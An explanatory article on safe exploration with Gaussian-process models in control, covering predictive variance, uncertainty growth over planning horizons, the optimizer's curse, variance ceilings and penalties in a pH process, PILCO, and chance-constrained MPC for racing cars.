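# Safe exploration with Gaussian-process models: keeping predicted states where the model has data

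## Why a plan that leaves the training data cannot be trusted

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a system behaves by acting on it without causing damage. A process engineer looking for a better operating point in a chemical plant faces this problem, as does a robot learning how its wheels grip on new ground. Usually a computer uses a learned model, which is a function fitted to past measurements that predicts what a given action will do in a given state. The computer tries many actions on the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

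A fitted function makes predictions even for states and actions unlike any in its training data, but those predictions are guesses. Some are far too optimistic, and a planner that searches for the best prediction tends to pick them. Engineers and experiment designers often address this with Gaussian-process regression, which gives each prediction a variance. The variance is small near past measurements and normally grows with distance from them, so a planner can stay where it is low or leave that region only in small steps. Whether this makes the plan safe depends on what the variance measures and on several settings that a person or a fitting routine must choose.

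### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. The textbook chapter *Regression*, by Carl Edward Rasmussen and Christopher Williams (2006), defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. In regression, these variables are the unknown function's values at different inputs. For example, the values at any five inputs are jointly normal under the GP, with some correlation between them.

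The correlation comes from the kernel, written k(x, x′), which says how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ are related. The most popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel. With a prior variance of 1 it is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same function value; inputs several ℓ apart have almost nothing to do with each other.

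Before any measurement, the GP's prediction is the same everywhere: a mean, which users normally set to zero, and the prior variance. Training data then change it. If y is the list of measured values and σ² the variance of the measurement noise, the mean and variance at a new input x become

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

Here c(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, so it shows how relevant each measurement is to the prediction at x. K holds the kernel values among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Taking the inverse discounts redundant measurements, so two taken at nearly the same input count for little more than one. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to what the measurements reveal about x. Its square root, the predictive standard deviation,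 is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the prediction.

When GPs model how a system moves, each one takes the current state and action as input and predicts one component of the next state. Engineers often already have a physics model and use the GPs to learn only its remaining error. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) describes this set-up as a nominal model plus a residual. With a zero prior mean, the GPs' correction fades far from the data, so the prediction there is the physics model's, with its errors uncorrected.

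### One measurement, worked through

With a squared-exponential kernel of prior variance 1 and a single noise-free measurement y, the predicted mean at distance d from the measurement is ky and the variance is 1 − k², where k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²). These formulas give the following figures.

| Distance from the measurement | Weight on y (ℓ = 1) | Standard deviation (ℓ = 1) | Standard deviation (ℓ = 3) |
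|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With a length scale of 1, a measurement has almost no influence at distance 2. With a length scale of 3, the same measurement appears to be informative much further out, and the standard deviation at distance 1 is 0.32 instead of 0.80. Suppose the function really varies on a scale of 1 and a planner must keep the standard deviation below 0.5. With the correct length scale, the planner stops 0.54 from the measurement. With a length scale of 3, it still enforces the limit, but the standard deviations it checks are too small, so it goes out to 1.61, where the correct standard deviation is 0.96 and the measurement provides practically no information.

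The opposite error, overestimating uncertainty, reduces performance but not safety. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1, then refitted it with the wrong length scales. With a length scale of 0.3, the error bars grew rapidly away from the data points, which would make a planner overly cautious. With a length scale of 3, the fit estimated the noise at 0.89, treating real variation in the function as measurement error. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026), a paper on where robots should take samples, also warns that overestimated length scales shrink the predictive variance. It proves that the predictive variance is a lower bound on the mean squared error, provided the correct settings are known in advance.

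A fitting routine usually picks the settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data as a whole. In Rasmussen and Williams's example, the marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true length scale than for the two wrong ones. But the problem has local optima, and Scampicchio and colleagues caution that the usual gradient-based search can give unreliable results that depend on where it started. Control papers then typically hold the fitted values fixed while computing error bounds, as *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) does. Any mistake in the fit therefore affects every bound computed from it.

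### What the variance leaves out

Even with perfect settings the variance has two limits that matter to a planner.

The model's predicted standard deviation levels off away from the data. In the table it is 0.99 at distance 2 and 1.00 at distance 4, and it would still be 1.00 at distance 4,000. The prior variance sets this ceiling, and it was chosen or fitted without data from that region. If the real function varies by 10 there, a standard deviation of 1 is far too small. Some planners add a penalty for variance to the objective they minimize, but well outside the data this penalty is flat, so it gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow back towards the data.

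The other limit is that s²(x) does not include the measured values y. With fixed kernel settings, the variance depends only on where the measurements were made and how noisy the instrument is. If two neighbouring measurements come out at 0.1 and 50, contradicting the smoothness that the kernel assumes, the variance between them does not change. The measured values can affect the variance only through refitting the kernel settings. This is convenient for planning experiments, since one can calculate how much a measurement would reduce the variance before making it. It is a weakness for safety, because a surprising measurement does not by itself increase the variance and so does not trigger a warning.

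The argument so far assumes that the variance is small only near data. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail completely for the squared-exponential kernel when the data are noise-free. Karvonen and Oates placed a grid of measurements in one corner of a square region and computed the variance over the rest. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance was essentially zero over a large neighbouring block without measurements, whereas it rose quickly outside the corner with kernels from the Matérn family, which assume a rougher function.

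In the one-point example, adding a second noise-free measurement half a unit behind the first, farther from the prediction point, lowers the standard deviation one unit in front of the first from 0.80 to 0.66. Under the roughest common Matérn kernel (Matérn-1/2, same length scale), it stays at 0.93. The squared-exponential kernel produces the drop because it assumes a function so smooth that two close values fix its slope, a third its curvature, and so on, until a dense enough patch of data determines the function everywhere. Real systems are rarely that smooth. Karvonen and Oates argue that estimating the length scale from data does not solve the problem, because a shorter length scale only slows the collapse of the variance.

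It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because real measurements are noisy and noise keeps the variance from collapsing so drastically. Still, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a small polynomial system and found that the uncertainty intervals of the squared-exponential family covered only about 34 per cent of test points, against 74.5 per cent for a Matérn-5/2 kernel. The Matérn model's mean predictions were worse, and the paper rated a squared-exponential variant best for overall accuracy among the practical choices. But coverage matters more for a controller that uses the variance to set safety limits, so choosing by average prediction error would have picked the wrong kernel.

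### Several steps ahead

A controller usually needs more than one prediction. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, applies only the first, measures the new state, and plans again. The number of steps it predicts ahead is called the horizon. Many chemical plants and robots use MPC because it can account for limits, such as a maximum temperature, while it plans.

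From the second step on, the model's input is itself a prediction. Say the predicted state has mean m and variance v. Two errors then go into the next prediction. The model is unsure of the function at m, which contributes the local variance s²(m). And the state may not be at m at all, in which case the function stretches or shrinks the discrepancy by its slope. Variances go with the square, so

next variance ≈ s²(m) + slope² × v

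Kocijan, Murray-Smith and colleagues give the full formula for many dimensions in *Gaussian Process Model Based Predictive Control*. Their formula has one more term, for the curvature of the variance. If the variance has a local minimum at m, a spread-out state also covers nearby points where the variance is higher.

Suppose the slope is 1.2 and the local variance is 0.01 at every step, starting from an exactly known state. Over the first five steps, the variance grows from 0.010 to 0.024, 0.045, 0.075 and 0.118. The standard deviation rises from 0.10 after one step to 0.34 after five and 0.92 after ten, even though the model is equally good at every point. With a slope of 0.8, the variance never exceeds 0.028, because the system damps its own errors. The same model can therefore support a long plan for a stable process but only a very short one for an unstable process. If the plan also drifts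 out of the data, the local variance climbs towards the prior value, and this increase carries into all later predictions.

The recursion also somewhat understates the uncertainty. It assumes the model's errors at different steps are independent, but they come from one unknown function evaluated at neighbouring states, so a model that predicts too little motion at one step will probably do so at the next. In the extreme case where the error is the same at every step, the standard deviation after five steps is 0.74, more than twice the 0.34 above.

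Ignoring the build-up of uncertainty is worse. In *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting a simulated chemical process ten steps ahead. The naive method treats each predicted mean as a measurement when predicting the next step. Its error bars were unrealistically small because they included only the local variance at each step. The other method passes the uncertainty forward, and its error bars were more realistic. On a chaotic time series, its results agreed with a brute-force simulation of many random futures.

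Replanning partly helps because an MPC controller measures the state again after every action, which keeps errors from accumulating as they do in the predicted trajectory. But the controller still relies on predictions several steps ahead to choose each action.

### Why searching for the best plan makes it worse

Up to here the plan was given. A planner compares many plans, and the comparison adds an error of its own.

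Suppose 100 plans all have a true objective value of 10, where lower is better, and the model's prediction for each has an independent random error with standard deviation 2. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest prediction, which averages about 5. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the lowest prediction averages about 9.5, which is a tolerable error. Searching more plans widens the gap. With a standard deviation of 2, the lowest prediction averages about 6.9 among 10 plans and about 3.5 among 1,000.

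Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect in decision analysis. They showed that the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their simulated figures, confirmed that it shrinks as those values move apart, because real differences then decide the choice more often than estimation errors do.

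This is a safety problem because some plans are more uncertain than others. Suppose 50 plans stay near the data, with a true cost of 9 and errors of 0.2, and 50 others leave it, with a true cost of 10 and errors of 2. The best-looking plan near the data will appear to cost about 8.5 and the best-looking plan away from it about 5.5, so the planner will almost always choose from the worse group. The search therefore makes the chosen plan look better than it is and also favours plans that go where the model has the least data.

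A GP has some protection against the optimizer's curse. The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards its prior expectation, and to pull noisier estimates harder. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later both took this approach. A GP's mean does this automatically, because it returns to the prior mean as data run out. If the true function were a random draw from the prior, the mean would be right on average even at an input that an optimiser had picked. The protection fails when the length scale is too long, when the underlying physics model is wrong far from the data, or when the planner follows only the mean through several steps and ignores the spread. Even when the mean is right on average, that is not enough if one of the possible outcomes is a crash.

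This effect also occurs in planners built on neural networks. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm had to pick up a cube using a world model, a learned model of how the scene responds to actions. In the failed attempts, the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the grasp missed it. A better search could not have helped, because the plan already scored well under the model. Training the model on those failures raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another.

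*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied errors in a learned score for how good a state is, leaving the dynamics unchanged. Harder search lowered the true result on every task but one. Ordinary checks did not reveal this. One scorer was 88 per cent accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the plans the planner considered had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. The exception was a window-opening task, where search helped even though most states lay outside the labelled data before any search. Predictions outside the data can therefore still be right, but leaving the data removes the reason to trust them.

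*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough model could escape the problem altogether. It calls a learned model exploitable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model ranks one way and reality the other. On any sufficiently rich set of policies the answer is discouraging: unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, it reverses at least one pair. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. But a reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and its existence does not mean that a planner will land on it. The paper's second result is more useful. It gives a safe horizon, the longest effective planning horizon at which no reversal can exceed a chosen tolerance ε on both sides:

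H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

where δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 1 per cent, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold brings it only to 101. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, so the formula does not carry over directly to GP models of continuous machines, but the trade-off between model error and horizon is the same one as in the variance recursion.

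Short horizons may be why the problem sometimes does not appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. That was one task, and the model was accurate on it. The alternative is to constrain where the plan may go. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, since penalising plans for straying from the data keeps the planner where its model is accurate.

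### Near the data is not the same as safe

The region where the model has data, the region where its predictions have low uncertainty, and the region that is safe are different, though easily confused. A method that keeps predicted states inside one of them does not automatically keep them inside the others.

In a hypothetical reactor, the pressure must stay below 10 bar, and a GP predicts it from the valve settings. Engineers have tested one setting many times on a reinforced rig and recorded 11 bar, so the model's variance there is tiny but the setting is dangerous. At a second setting, the predicted pressure is 6 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5, which leaves a wide margin. At a third, the prediction is also 6 bar, but the standard deviation is 3. The true pressure may well be below the limit, but the prediction is too uncertain to rely on. A fourth setting has the same prediction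 and standard deviation as the second, but it is far from the nearest measurement. Its standard deviation is small only because the model's length scale is too long, so the prediction is not a reliable guide to the real pressure.

The data region is the part of the input space close enough to training data for the variance to be small. This definition can fail, as in the fourth setting, where the variance is small but there is no data nearby. The safe set, by contrast, contains the states or settings that the method's current model places within the safety limit after allowing for uncertainty. A ceiling on the variance keeps a plan in the data region but does not rule out the first setting. A pressure limit that uses only the predicted mean would allow the third. In a moving system, safety also depends on what happens later, since a car can be on the road and within its speed limit but still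 be going too fast for the next bend.

The usual way to allow for uncertainty is a confidence band, which is the predicted mean plus or minus β times the predictive standard deviation. With β = 2, the band at the second setting runs from 5 to 7 bar, below the limit, so that setting belongs to the safe set. The third setting is excluded because its band runs from 0 to 12 bar and extends above the limit.

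If the model is correct and the input is chosen in advance, the band with β = 2 contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. A planner needs a stronger guarantee because it visits many inputs and uses the model to choose them. If ten independent predictions each hold with 95 per cent probability, the probability that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for bounds that hold at all inputs and all times at once. Existing theorems provide such bounds by setting β from the noise level, the data so far and an assumption about how rough the unknown function can be.

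Many proofs state that assumption in terms of the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly the set of functions one can build by adding up kernel-shaped bumps. The norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, a function that goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 has a norm of at least 1.5. The same change over a distance of 0.5 requires a norm of at least 4.1, and over 0.1 at least 20. Most safety proofs need a known upper bound on the norm, but measurements can only give a lower bound, because the function could have an unobserved spike between any two measured points.

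A Lipschitz constant is a simpler assumption of the same kind: an upper limit L on how fast the function can change per unit of distance. If a measured setting gives 6 bar, the safety limit is 10 bar and L is 2 bar per unit, then every setting within 2 units is safe, whatever the kernel. Engineers can sometimes derive L from physics, which is rarely possible for an RKHS norm. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) use Lipschitz constants to avoid needing the norm. They bound the error at every point of a fine grid, then use the constants to bound it between grid points. A finer grid increases the multiplier only slowly, with the logarithm of the number of grid points.

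Lederer and colleagues assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP prior, whereas the RKHS proofs assume that it is a fixed function of bounded norm. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a random draw from a GP lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one. An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore has to decide which assumption describes the machine. Both assumptions depend on the kernel's length scale.

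## A pH neutralisation process: putting a ceiling on predicted variance

The most direct way to keep a plan near the data is to forbid any action whose predicted variance exceeds a fixed ceiling. Kocijan and colleagues tried this in 2004 on a simulated chemical process. Kocijan, Murray-Smith and colleagues had already used a GP's variance to control a simulated nonlinear system in *Predictive control with Gaussian process models* (2003). But the limit takes its plainest form in the 2004 study, so it is easy to see there what it achieves and how it can fail.

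### The plant and its model

The process neutralises a stream of acid by mixing it in a tank with base and a buffer solution, which resists changes in pH. A probe downstream measures the pH of the outflow, and the controller adjusts only the flow of base. The process is strongly nonlinear because the effect of extra base on the pH depends on the current pH.

To produce training data, Kocijan and colleagues changed the base flow at random every 50 seconds and recorded the pH every 25 seconds. This gave 400 samples, or nearly three hours of simulated operation. Most were below pH 7, so the model had little information about alkaline conditions. The GP predicts the next pH from the last three pH values and the last three base flows.

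They then tested the model on a gentler signal, in which the base flow changed only every 500 seconds. The root-mean-square error was 0.19 pH units. The log density error, which rises when errors are large compared with the predicted standard deviation, was 1.99. By the usual formula, a constant standard deviation of 0.19 would give a score of about −0.2, and one of 0.07 would give about 2.0. The model's error bars therefore seem to have been two to three times too narrow.

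*Nonlinear Predictive Control with a Gaussian Process Model*, a 2005 follow-up chapter by Kocijan and Murray-Smith, tested a model with the same fitted settings on a signal that resembled the training data, and the error bars were about right. But a controller that holds a process at a set-point changes its input slowly, so the gentler signal is probably the more relevant test.

### The ceiling

Every 25 seconds the controller solves this problem:

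minimise [r(k+8) − ŷ(k+8)]²

subject to var ŷ(k+8) ≤ k_v

Here k is the current sample, ŷ is the predicted pH (its mean enters the squared error) and k_v is the variance ceiling. The reference r approaches the set-point exponentially from the current pH. Eight samples span 200 seconds. The optimiser searches for a single base flow to hold over that time, but the controller applies it for only 25 seconds before solving the problem again. The variance at step 8 includes the uncertainty that builds up over the earlier steps.

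The general formulation also allows limits on the base flow, on the state and on how fast each may change. Kocijan and colleagues left these out to isolate the effect of the variance ceiling, so nothing in the test limited the pH itself. The ceiling applies only at step 8, so a plan may pass through a more uncertain state before then if the process damps its errors enough for the variance to fall back under the ceiling by step 8.

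Without the ceiling, the predicted standard deviation rose whenever the set-point moved into the region with few data. Limiting it to 0.15 pH units kept the controller out of that region, so the pH never reached the set-points inside it. Kocijan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and safety.

The gap is permanent because the model is fixed. Running the process at the edge of the data region would produce new measurements there, but this controller does not add them to its training set. The study acknowledges other limits: the test was a simulation, nobody had derived stability conditions for such controllers, and the work was "only a feasibility test". The narrow error bars are also a concern. If the test on the gentler signal is representative, typical errors could be about 0.4 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.15.

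Measurement noise makes the ceiling harder to choose. The predicted variance in the 2004 study combines uncertainty about the function, which more data would reduce, with noise, which more data would not reduce. The fitted noise had a standard deviation of about 0.07, if one reads the printed value as a logarithm and assumes that the paper swapped it with its neighbour. Suppose a process damps errors with a slope of 0.8 per step and the model knows the function perfectly. Noise of 0.07 alone then produces a standard deviation of 0.115 after eight steps, which is most of the 0.15 limit. With noise of 0.1, the figure is 0.16, and no plan can meet the limit, however much data the engineer collects. One remedy is to apply the ceiling only to the uncertainty about the function.

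### A penalty instead of a ceiling

In the 2005 chapter, Kocijan and Murray-Smith repeated the experiment with a limit of 0.25. Neither publication derives its limit from a requirement of the plant. The chapter also tests an alternative that needs no limit at all, in which the controller minimises the expected squared error:

E[(r − ŷ)²] = (r − mean)² + variance

The variance appears because the pH can miss the target if the predicted mean is off target or if the actual pH differs from that mean. An uncertain plan therefore receives a higher penalty than a certain one with the same mean.

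Suppose there are two plans for a target of pH 7. The first has a predicted mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The second has a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. A planner that considers only the mean picks the first plan, while one that minimises expected squared error picks the second. A ceiling of 0.25 on the standard deviation also leads to the second plan, because it rules out the first.

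In the simulation, too, the penalty kept the process out of the uncertain region but left a lasting error. It took less computation than the ceiling. Where this is not cautious enough, Kocijan and Murray-Smith suggest multiplying the variance by a weight λ. With λ = 2, the standard deviation fell and the mean behaviour changed little.

A simple example shows why doubling the weight has so little effect. Suppose the set-point is pH 7.5 and the standard deviation rises in a straight line from 0.1 at pH 6.5 to 0.3 at pH 7.5. The controller then settles at these points:

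| Rule | Settles at pH | Standard deviation there |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 7.50 | 0.30 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 7.44 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 7.39 | 0.28 |
| Ceiling of 0.25 | 7.25 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling of 0.15 | 6.75 | 0.15 |

The penalty would need a weight of 25 to settle where the ceiling of 0.15 does. A weight of 1 is correct if only squared error matters and the variance is accurate, but it is much too small if entering unknown conditions could do damage that the squared error does not measure.

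A large enough tracking error can also outweigh the penalty. If the target moves to pH 8, a plan with a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 still has a cost of 0.25, while staying at 6.7 now has a cost of 1.69 + 0.04 = 1.73. The planner leaves the data region unless λ exceeds 8. A more distant target needs a larger weight, because the squared error grows without limit while the variance levels off away from the data. A ceiling on the variance excludes the same plans whatever the target. Kocijan and Murray-Smith accordingly suggest that a ceiling may be the better option when entering unknown regions is very undesirable.

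Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) still used expected squared error in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, applying it to a simulated polymerisation reactor whose temperature had to stay within 2 °C of its set-point. Their controller starts with data from a single batch and refits the model after each new one, which the 2004 controller could not do. After four batches, the tracking error was 83 per cent lower than in the initial run, and the controller performed about as well as one that had the full process model. The variance penalty did not leave a large permanent gap here because new measurements reduced the variance along the path the controller used.

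### When the ceiling leaves no permitted action

A ceiling can fail more abruptly than a penalty. In the pH process, an operator sets the buffer flow by hand, and the model does not take it as an input. Suppose the operator reduces this flow and the pH drifts up to 8.5. For every available base flow, the state predicted 200 seconds ahead now has a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.4. With a ceiling of 0.25, the optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. Cutting the base flow would bring the process back towards the data, but the ceiling rules that out too. The controller therefore needs a separate rule for infeasible problems.

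The usual remedy is to soften the limit. The optimiser may exceed the ceiling by an amount ε, called a slack variable, but pays for it:

minimise (tracking error)² + ρε

subject to standard deviation ≤ ceiling + ε, with ε ≥ 0

This version always has a solution, and in the buffer example a large ρ steers the process towards the least uncertain state within reach. In normal operation, a large enough ρ gives the same result as the hard ceiling. In the table's example, with a ceiling of 0.15, any ρ of 7.5 or more holds the process at pH 6.75. With ρ = 5, it settles at pH 7.0, where the standard deviation is 0.2. The ρ needed depends on the set-point, and rises to 17.5 if the set-point moves from 7.5 to 8.5. An engineer who chooses ρ by testing nearby set-points may therefore find that the predicted uncertainty exceeds the ceiling at a more distant one.

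Engineers can soften other kinds of limit in the same way. For example, the reactor controller of Tan and colleagues uses chance constraints, which require the temperature to stay within its range with at least a stated probability. Softening these constraints would keep the optimiser from failing mid-batch, but it would remove the guarantee, because the optimiser could then return a solution with a lower probability whenever the stated one was hard to meet.

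A stricter approach is to make the controller recursively feasible, so that if it has a permitted plan now, it will also have one at the next step. Scampicchio and colleagues list this property, together with keeping to the limits during operation, among the three main challenges for GP-based MPC. Updating the model makes recursive feasibility harder to ensure, because a plan that met the limits under the old model may violate them under the new one. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) handles this by keeping a collection of GP models and letting the optimiser interpolate freely between them. New data can then improve performance without removing feasibility.

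### When the cost rewards uncertainty

A squared-error cost penalises uncertainty because it curves upwards everywhere. If the outcome is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than predicted, the worse case adds more cost than the better case removes. With a linear cost the two cases cancel, so uncertainty makes no difference. Tan and colleagues ran a second test in which the controller maximised a linear objective, the expected mass of product. The variance drops out of that objective, so only the chance constraints can make the controller cautious.

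A cost that levels off far from the target can make uncertainty attractive. An example is

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance from the target. It is close to 0 near the target and close to 1 beyond a distance of about 3. If the predicted distance is m and its variance is v, the expected cost is

1 − exp(−m² / 2(1 + v)) / √(1 + v)

| Predicted distance | Levelling cost, no uncertainty | Levelling cost, SD 2 | Squared cost, no uncertainty | Squared cost, SD 2 |
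|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 | 13 |

At a predicted distance of 3 from the target, a plan with no uncertainty has an expected cost of 0.99, while one with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected cost of only 0.82. The certain plan is almost sure to miss, whereas the uncertain plan has some chance of landing near the target, and a larger miss would add little to the cost. When the predicted state is at the target, the certain plan has the lower expected cost, because uncertainty can only make things worse. Expected cost is lowest with no uncertainty up to a distance of 1, and with a variance of m² − 1 at any greater distance m. At a distance of 3, this is a standard deviation of about 2.8.

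The same GP can therefore support a planner that avoids unknown states or one that seeks them out, even if both minimise expected cost. Neither cost function has an explicit exploration term, so an engineer who replaced one with the other to make the optimisation run more smoothly could unintentionally change how the controller treats unknown states.

### PILCO and its successor

The best-known method to use this effect is PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), which *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes in full. PILCO searches for a policy, a fixed rule that turns each state into an action, rather than replanning at each step as MPC does. It begins with random actions and fits a GP to the resulting data. It then predicts the spread of states over a whole trial and adjusts the policy to reduce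 the expected cost. Finally, it runs the policy on the machine, adds the new data and repeats the cycle.

PILCO's default cost function levels off with distance from the target. Deisenroth and colleagues chose it because the worst predicted deviation dominates a squared cost, making that cost a poor guide early on, when predictions are very uncertain. They also point out that while the predicted states are far from the target, the default cost makes the policy favour states where the model is poor, and visiting them supplies the missing data. Once the predictions come close to the target, the policy favours well-known states.

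One of their tasks is to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart and balance it upright. The tip of the hanging pole is 1 metre from its target and the cost function is 0.25 metres wide, so the starting distance is 4 in the units used above. Without uncertainty, the cost there is 0.9997, and small changes to the policy barely affect it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the one-dimensional formula gives 0.91, and the gradient is large enough to guide the optimiser. In simulation, PILCO succeeded in 94.5 per cent of cases. When Deisenroth and colleagues used only the model's mean prediction, it never succeeded. They explain that predictions outside the data were then essentially arbitrary and did not come near the target, so the gradients vanished.

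This exploration is efficient but not inherently safe. A swinging pole can enter unknown states without harm, but a chemical reactor often cannot. Adding a penalty for collisions can make PILCO more careful. In a test with a robot arm among obstacles, it found paths around them without any collisions, even during training, and kept well clear while the model was still uncertain. This protection depends on the predicted variance being accurate. Deisenroth and colleagues note that PILCO treats model error as independent noise at every step, which can understate the uncertainty, although their approximation of the predictions usually errs on the side of caution.

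The cost function has remained popular. Cali', Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization*, used versions of it on the same cart-and-pole task in a faster descendant of PILCO. Methods for planning experiments go further and deliberately seek out high variance to learn from it.

Kamthe and Deisenroth (2018), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control*, turned PILCO into an MPC method that replans at every step and immediately adds each new measurement to the model. With the levelling cost, it needed about 60 per cent as much experience as PILCO on two simulated tasks. Replanning also let a version that ignored the variance succeed on the cart and pole, but that version failed completely on a double pendulum, which they attribute to too little exploration.

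They then limited the state with a wall across the cart's track near the target and a blocked range of angles for the inner pendulum. In these tests the MPC planners used a squared cost, which does not reward uncertainty. One version required only the predicted mean to stay within the limit, while the other required the state to stay within it with at least 95 per cent probability, so its margin widened with the variance.

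| Method | Cart and pole: violations in 100 trials | Double pendulum: violations in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 16 | 23 |
| MPC, limit on the mean | 21 | 26 |
| MPC, limit with 95 per cent probability | 3 | 11 |

Including the predicted variance in the limit cut violations by a factor of seven on one task and by more than half on the other. The 11 violations do not necessarily contradict the 95 per cent requirement, because it applies to each predicted state, while a trial contains many states and fails if any of them crosses the limit. Unlike the ceiling in the pH study, this limit lets the planner enter states with high predicted variance if they are far enough from the wall.

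## Race cars and a bioprocess: wider safety margins where predictions are less certain

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) presents a controller fast enough to race miniature cars. It uses a limit like Kamthe and Deisenroth's, with a margin that widens as the variance grows. An engineer must specify the limits beforehand, such as the edges of a track. The method doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody has specified, whereas a ceiling on variance might avoid one by accident.

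### Turning a probability into a margin

A chance constraint has the form

Pr(state within its limits) ≥ p

Calculating this probability for every candidate plan would be slow. If the predicted state has a normal distribution, though, the constraint reduces to an ordinary limit on the mean. Suppose a car's predicted distance from the centreline has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the edge of the track is at distance b. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5 per cent of the time, so the car stays inside that edge with at least 95 per cent probability if

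μ ≤ b − 1.645 s

If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m across the track, the planner must keep it at least 0.16 m from the edge. On a less familiar surface, where the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the margin grows to 0.49 m. Requiring a 99 per cent probability of staying on the track, instead of 95 per cent, raises the multiplier on the standard deviation to 2.33. The margin depends only on uncertainty in the direction of the edge, so uncertainty about how far along a straight the car will be does not widen it.

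Satisfying several limits at once requires larger margins. One simple method divides the permitted risk equally among the limits. With four limits and a total risk of 5 per cent, each gets 1.25 per cent, and the multiplier rises to 2.24. The preprint by Hewing and colleagues contains a formula that divides the probability of success instead, which should not be copied because it would give a negative margin in this example. Hewing and colleagues warn that dividing the risk can be too conservative and suggest bounding the risk of breaking each limit separately.

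The formula for the race track is different and covers position errors in every direction. The predicted position must stay within a circle around a point on the centreline, and the margin is a multiple of the largest standard deviation in any direction. At 95 per cent the multiplier is 2.45, so a standard deviation of 0.1 m requires a margin of about 0.24 m from the circle's edge. This margin is larger than necessary on a straight, because part of it guards against errors along the track.

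### What the controller predicts

Each prediction starts from a simple physical model f and adds a learned correction g:

next state = f(state, action) + B [g(state, action) + w]

Here w is random noise, and the matrix B selects the components of the state that the correction affects. A car's state has six components: two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed, and yaw rate (how fast the car turns). Position and heading follow from the other three by geometry, so only those three need a correction. The correction does not depend on where the car is on the track, so the GPs take five inputs (the two speeds, the yaw rate, the motor command and the steering angle), and data from one corner help in every similar corner.

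The Gaussian process is trained on the differences between the measured next state and the physical model's prediction. Where it has little data, its correction to the physical model shrinks and its variance rises, which widens the safety margin.

A normal distribution does not stay normal when it passes through a curved function. At every step, Hewing and colleagues replace the result with a normal distribution, using a straight-line approximation of the model around the predicted mean. Stricter methods are slow and very conservative, so they use this faster approximation and acknowledge that it gives up strict guarantees.

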